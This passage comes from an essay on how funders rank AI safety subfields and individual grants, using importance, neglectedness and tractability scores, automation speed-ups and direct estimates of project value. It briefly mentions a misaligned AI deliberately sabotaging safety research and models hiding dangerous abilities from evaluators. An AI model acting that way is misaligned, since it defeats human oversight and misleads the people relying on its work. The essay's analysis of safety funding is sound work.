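| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
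| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge) | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |
| **Capabilities** | | | **6.45** |
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training and running models more efficiently | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Training after the initial stage | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
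| Better algorithms for initial training | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |

Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area, mainly because their researchers can measure success more easily. The exception is initial training, where a shortage of computing power would hold back even an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

These scores are rough. The analysis took about a week, combines its author's judgement with ratings from three AI models, and uses weights the author is unsure of. A commenter also disputed the scores for task length, arguing that once AI can handle tasks that take a week, capabilities researchers will have to wait a long time to find out whether a new model is better, while many alignment researchers could still work with tasks that take minutes or hours. If the commenter is right, the gap between safety and capabilities is smaller than the table shows.

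### Leaving easily automated work until later

If AI will soon make research in an area ten times faster, a year's work there today achieves what will later take about five weeks. The same analysis therefore recommends that people concentrate on new ideas, threat modelling and detailed research proposals, and defer engineering-heavy work that AI will soon do well. By this argument, evaluations and control should rank lower as areas for humans to work in now, and alignment theory should rank higher.

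However, the world may need some of the easily automated work before AI can do it. Companies are releasing models now, and somebody has to test them. AI labour may not be safe to use without control research, because a misaligned system could deliberately do poor safety research or sabotage it. Safety researchers will also need benchmarks, datasets and software before AI can take over their routine tasks. And if AI speeds up capabilities research first, as the scores suggest, dangerous systems could arrive before safety research speeds up.

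An analyst can weigh the two sides with one formula. Let p be the chance that the results are needed before AI speeds up the area, and s the size of the speed-up. Work done now keeps

p + (1 − p)/s

of the value it would have if no speed-up were coming. With p at 40% and s at 10, this is 0.4 + 0.06, or 46%. The area should then stay ahead of one that AI can't speed up only if its ordinary score is at least 2.2 times as high. With p at 90%, the work keeps 91% of its value and there is little reason to wait.

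The formula applies better to projects than to whole subfields. For example, running a standard test on next year's models can wait, because an AI agent may do it cheaply by then, but deciding what the test should measure is urgent if companies will rely on the test in the meantime.

### What AI's mathematical results change

AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. The survey respondents who rated theory low on tractability did so before these results, so an analyst has good reason to revisit those ratings.

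AI labour should help most where safety researchers have already stated a precise problem. Questions from cryptography or computational complexity are often this precise. AI is now good at finding proofs, partly because a computer can check whether they are correct. In alignment theory, however, deciding what to prove is often the harder step. A theorem about a "safe" agent is useless if its definition of safety leaves out the behaviour people are worried about, and a proof checker can't detect that omission.

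The size of the gain depends on how researchers divide their time. If proofs take 30% of their time and AI cuts that to almost nothing, the whole project goes about 1.4 times as fast. If proofs take 80%, it goes five times as fast. AI may also speed up the choice of definitions, since researchers who can see a definition's consequences within hours will abandon a bad one sooner.

The ten-area analysis supports the same distinction. Suppose the mathematical results justify raising alignment theory's score for insight from 1.5 to 7.5. Its weighted average then rises from 4.04 to about 5.1, still below interpretability's. If its score for ease of checking also rises to 7.5, the average becomes about 6.9, the highest of any safety area. An analyst should therefore raise the tractability of theory substantially only for problems where people could recognise a solution.

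Theory is also becoming less neglected. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. It aims to hire 10 to 30 by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, which recommends the work to mathematicians as "un-automatable". McAleese's list has only 12 active FTEs in agent foundations and other theoretical safety research. If 100 mathematicians joined them, the neglectedness term would fall about ninefold, so the marginal value of theory would fall even if tractability rose fivefold.

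### When to redo a ranking

The growth rates show how long a lead can last. If the top subfield's score is g times the runner-up's, and effort in the two multiplies by a and b each year, they will be level after

ln(g) ÷ ln(a/b) years

Suppose one subfield scores twice as high as another but grows 71% a year, as non-technical staff did after 2022, while the other grows 26% a year, as technical staff did. The lead disappears in about 2.3 years. If funding instead triples effort in the leading subfield each year, the lead lasts less than ten months.

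A reasonable rule is to redo the ranking once a year, and sooner if effort in a leading subfield has doubled relative to competing subfields. Smaller changes rarely matter, because the tractability estimates are uncertain by a factor of three or more. A funder should also redo the ranking when AI becomes able to do a large part of a subfield's work, or when an event the forecasts depended on, such as a stock market listing or a new law, happens or fails to happen.

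Between full revisions, anyone can update the neglectedness term by multiplying the old score by the old headcount and dividing by the new headcount. The evaluations score of 4.0 in the illustrative ranking was based on 150 people, so it falls to 2.0 when there are 300. This only works if the author published the headcount and its date next to the score.

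## When to estimate a project's value directly instead

Even a ranking revised every year only identifies a promising subfield, and a funder still has to choose grants within it. Michael Dickens, writing as a donor who had just made such a choice, argues that importance, neglectedness and tractability are much better for choosing a subfield than for choosing grants. These factors assess problems, but a donor who wants to support interpretability has to fund a particular team with a plan. A donor who knows enough about that plan to estimate its effect should do so directly instead of relying on them.

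Dickens's alternative is to estimate a project's marginal impact and then adjust for the strength of the evidence. This usually means starting from what an organisation has already achieved and judging whether new funding would be as effective as past funding. Crowding still matters, but it is judged by how much more money that one organisation can use well.

Other critics add that projects within a subfield differ so much that the subfield's average is a poor guide to the value of any one project. Suppose one project in ten is at least ten times as good as the median project in its subfield, and evaluations projects are typically twice as good as interpretability projects. If the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a random evaluations project beats a random interpretability project only about 61% of the time. A funder who could always spot the best of ten projects in a subfield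 would typically do about 15 times as well as the median, while picking the better subfield would only double the typical project's value.

Real evaluators can't identify the best project so reliably. In Sempere's (2022) *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, six researchers compared nine large grants four years after the funder made them. In one set of comparisons, a fellowship programme came out at about 660 times the value of a university project on machine-learning security. The estimates also depended on the method used. Five researchers each estimated the value of four of the grants by two methods, and in 8 of the 20 cases the two 90% ranges didn't overlap. Sempere considers such quick comparisons useful for a first evaluation or for finding disagreements, but recommends explicitly modelling the pathway to impact when a decision is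 weighty.

### Why the three factors still help

Funders can estimate a project's value directly only if they know about the project, and a funder new to a field doesn't know of any. Suppose each of four subfields has 50 possible projects and a careful estimate takes two weeks. Estimating all 200 would take one grantmaker nearly eight years. Even rough scores for the four subfields can help the grantmaker decide where to start.

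Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* describes this process for whole causes. Staff look for causes that seem strong on some combination of the three factors, then talk to a few experts and read some background. If a cause still looks promising, they have many more conversations and sometimes make "learning grants" to find out what there is to fund. They then estimate whether it has enough opportunities above their bar for cost-effectiveness to justify looking for a specialist to run it.

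A compromise is to score the best project in each subfield instead of the whole subfield. Importance is then the good the project would do if it succeeded, tractability is its chance of success, and neglectedness is how little attention it has received. This helps when the average project in a subfield is poor but one overlooked idea is excellent.

### Estimating what the next $1 million would buy

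The analyst first describes what the next $1 million would pay for, which is seldom an average project. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A little more money would have gone to one of the other 41 proposals, so an estimate of that money's value should start with those.

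An analyst who estimates a project's value directly needs an outcome that people can recognise. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, one reader thought $8 million might improve AI policy by 5%, since influential think tanks were asking for $2–5 million. Another thought 32.5 good explanatory videos would improve the US government's competence on AI risk by more than 5%, because its present competence was close to zero. That reader also warned that almost any clarification of "5%" would change the estimates drastically.

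Suppose a $1 million evaluations project would build a test for whether a model can hide dangerous abilities from its evaluators. At the earlier figure of $300,000 per person, the money would pay three people for a little over a year. The estimates below are invented.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that the team builds a test that works | 40% |
| Chance that developers then adopt it and act on the results | 25% |
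| Share of all AI risk removed if they do | 0.1% |
| Share of that benefit that no other team would have brought | 30% |
| Expected share of all AI risk removed | 0.003% |

The project is worth 3 units on the scale of the illustrative ranking, where one unit is a hundred-thousandth of all AI risk. The three-factor score for evaluations was 4.0 units per person-year, so 3.3 person-years should be worth about 13 units, 4.4 times the direct estimate.

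This disagreement is modest, given that the 80% range for the three-factor score also extended about 4.4-fold in each direction, but it is still worth investigating. The project may be worse than most evaluations work, in which case the funder should look for another. The direct estimate may also leave out benefits, such as software that other teams could reuse or the experience the three people would gain.

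The three-factor inputs may instead be too generous. They imply that doubling the evaluations workforce, at a cost of $45 million a year, would remove 0.6% of all AI risk, while the direct estimate implies that forty-five projects like this one would remove only 0.135%. Cutting tractability from 10% to about 2.3% would bring the three-factor result down to 3 units. Estimating a few unrelated projects would help locate the error. If they are all near 3 units, the analyst should suspect the subfield's inputs, or a benefit missing from every direct estimate. If they range from 1 unit to 50, the subfield's average may be right but of little use for choosing a grant.

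The analyst can also combine the two results, which is one way to make Dickens's adjustment for the strength of evidence. If both seem equally reliable, their geometric mean is about 6.3 units. If the direct estimate deserves three times as much weight, the combined figure is about 4.4. Combining them works best when their errors are independent, because two estimates that rely on the same guess about what developers will adopt can agree and both be wrong.

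Sometimes a funder only needs to know how large a project's effect must be to beat an alternative. In one argument from development economics, all the world's economists from 1960 to 2010 cost about $300 billion. The same money would have returned $516 billion if spent on an anti-poverty programme that returned $1.72 per dollar. China's change of economic policy produced an estimated $14 trillion of extra output, so economists needed to make that change only about 4 percentage points more likely to do more good than the programme. This comparison doesn't require estimating the size of world poverty or how many people work on it.

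The same approach shows which disagreements matter in the evaluations example. Suppose a rival grant is worth 13 units. The team's project would be worth only 7.5 even if the team were certain to build a working test. The funder can therefore stop debating the team's ability and ask whether developers would use the test and how much risk its use would remove.

### Working backwards from a plan

Another way to find projects is to write down a plan that would make advanced AI acceptably safe, list everything the plan requires, and look for what is missing. This can reveal work that no one has named or staffed yet, which a ranking of existing subfields would leave out.

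Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* uses other industries as a model. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and disease surveillance, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. AI had nothing comparable until recently, so Project Tailwind looks for founders to build such institutions. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* starts from the technology instead, with research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

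Working backwards is most useful when a plan needs all its parts. Suppose a plan has five parts, four with an 80% chance of being ready in time and one with a 10% chance. If the chances are independent, the whole plan has about a 4.1% chance of success. Raising the weakest part's chance to 20% doubles this to 8.2%, while raising one of the others to 90% brings it only to 4.6%. But a missing part is worth supplying only if the rest of the plan is likely to work. If the other four parts had only a 20% chance each, the same improvement to the weakest part would add less than 0.02 percentage points.

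The plan itself may also be wrong. An analyst can reduce this risk by writing several plans and favouring work that many of them need. A gap in a plan also isn't always neglected. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* warns that other people may already be working on the ideas it lists for Project Tailwind's founders. The analyst still has to find out who is working on the gap and estimate what another team would add.

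### Holding a portfolio

Uncertainty about a ranking may be a reason to fund several subfields, but it isn't sufficient by itself. Suppose two equally tractable subfields each receive $10 million, returns are logarithmic, and a funder has another $10 million. If the first subfield certainly has an importance of 3 and the second an importance of 1, the first should get all the new money. If there is a 40% chance that these values are reversed, the expected importance is 2.2 for the first and 1.8 for the second, and the best split is $6.5 million and $3.5 million.

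A donor with less than about $2.2 million should still give everything to the first subfield, because that amount isn't enough to bring the subfield's marginal value down to the second's. Large funders need a portfolio because their own grants use up the best opportunities. A small donor can treat the whole field as the portfolio and fund whichever part most needs money. An exception is a small grant from which the donor would learn something useful about where to give next.

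Portfolios also suit work in which most projects fail. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund for early-stage projects. The fund expects most of its grants to return little and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. If each grant has an independent 5% chance of such a success, seven grants have a 30% chance of producing at least one, and 50 grants have a 92% chance. A donor should therefore judge such a fund on its grants as a whole, and only after it has made many.

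The fund accepts applications from anyone because it expects many of its best grants to fund ideas it wouldn't have known to ask for. A funder with a ranking could leave room for such ideas by reserving some money for proposals outside its favoured subfields. Coefficient Giving also diversifies across possible arrival dates for transformative AI. One of its teams plans for arrival within the next few years, while teams organised by theme hedge across earlier and later dates.

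### When a person's skills matter more

A subfield's score estimates what a typical newcomer would add. 80,000 Hours treats personal fit as a further factor because few people are equally good at everything and fit multiplies the value of a person's work. In the illustrative ranking, evaluations scored 4.0 and interpretability 2.0. Someone who would be three times as productive as a typical interpretability researcher, but only 1.2 times as productive as a typical evaluator, would contribute 6.0 units a year in interpretability and 4.8 in evaluations.

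The gap is wider if an employer would fill either job anyway. If the next-best candidate for each job is a typical worker, the newcomer adds only what they produce beyond that worker's output. That is (3 − 1) × 2.0, or 4.0 units, in interpretability, and (1.2 − 1) × 4.0, or 0.8 units, in evaluations. The newcomer then adds five times as much in interpretability, even though it has half the score of evaluations. This calculation leaves out whatever the displaced candidate does instead, which could narrow the gap.

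The role can matter as much as the subfield. For example, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving might direct $30 million in a year. If one candidate's judgement would make that money do 10% more good than another's, the difference would be worth an extra $3 million, enough to fund about ten researchers for a year. Good judgement about people and plans is probably worth more in grantmaking than in a job where it improves only one person's research.

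Founding an organisation also takes particular skills. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind applicants lists technical ability, auditing experience and a record of identifying talent among the desired strengths. It recommends considering an existing organisation when the work benefits from that organisation's size, expertise or relationships. A neglected problem may therefore need a new team at an established institute more than a new institute.

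People also often have better evidence about their fit than about a subfield's importance. A short project or course can show within weeks whether someone is good at the work. A beginner who hasn't tried anything has less evidence, and can use a ranking to decide what to try first.

### How funders choose in practice

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) marks eight areas as favourites and sets a high bar for three. The favourites include four of the five areas in adversarial machine learning, which stress-tests AI systems, but only one of the seven in model transparency. The request gives no scores for importance, neglectedness or tractability. Staff chose areas they thought offered "high leverage", but cautioned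 that the list favoured areas their evaluators knew and wasn't meant to identify the objectively most important work.

Some of the reasoning still resembles the three factors. The funder wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders because those were already the most widely studied way to find features inside a model, which is an argument from neglectedness. But importance alone clearly wasn't enough to make an area a favourite. The funder thought it an important possibility that no existing approach would work for superintelligent systems, yet it set a high bar for entirely new approaches, as it did for two other areas.

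In its governance *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving asked mainly about the applicant and the plan. The call closed in January 2026, when staff decided to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. One criterion was cost-effectiveness, which meant a reasonable budget for the planned work, including the time the project would take from other people, rather than an estimate of risk removed per dollar.

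The table compares these criteria with those for other decisions.

| Decision | Stated criteria | Are the three factors named? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: which causes to enter | Importance, neglectedness and tractability, then enough grants above the bar | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving: technical research areas, 2025 | Leverage, and relevance to near-human-level or superintelligent AI | No |
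| Coefficient Giving: governance proposals | Theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, risks, cost-effectiveness, scale | No |
| Coefficient Giving: projects to improve high-stakes decisions | Chance of success, and impact if successful | No |
| UK Alignment Project: research proposals | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and a team and budget likely to deliver | No |

The call for projects to improve high-stakes decisions comes closest to estimating a project's value directly, because multiplying its two main criteria gives the project's expected impact.

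Coefficient Giving does use the three factors within AI safety when it decides which projects to start. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which junior grantmakers interview outside experts and assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects. Defenders of the framework expect it to help at this stage, when there may be no team or budget to evaluate. The stage matters a great deal at Coefficient Giving because, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, most of its grants come from its own research rather than from applications.

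Coefficient Giving's biomedical team uses the factors more explicitly within its own field. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Funding Criteria*, "neglected" often means that a problem receives little money relative to the years of healthy life lost to it. Funders can calculate this ratio because health researchers publish estimates of each disease's burden. AI safety funders have no equivalent figure for deception or loss of control.

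The UK programme's criteria are closer to those of an ordinary research funder. UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025) lists criteria that partly correspond to importance and tractability: whether a proposal addresses the programme's objectives and whether the plan is realistic. Proposals can get credit for filling gaps in knowledge and for going beyond incremental improvements, but no criterion covers how many other people work on the problem. A novel project in a crowded subfield could therefore score well, while a project repeating an important experiment that nobody else has checked might lose marks for innovation.
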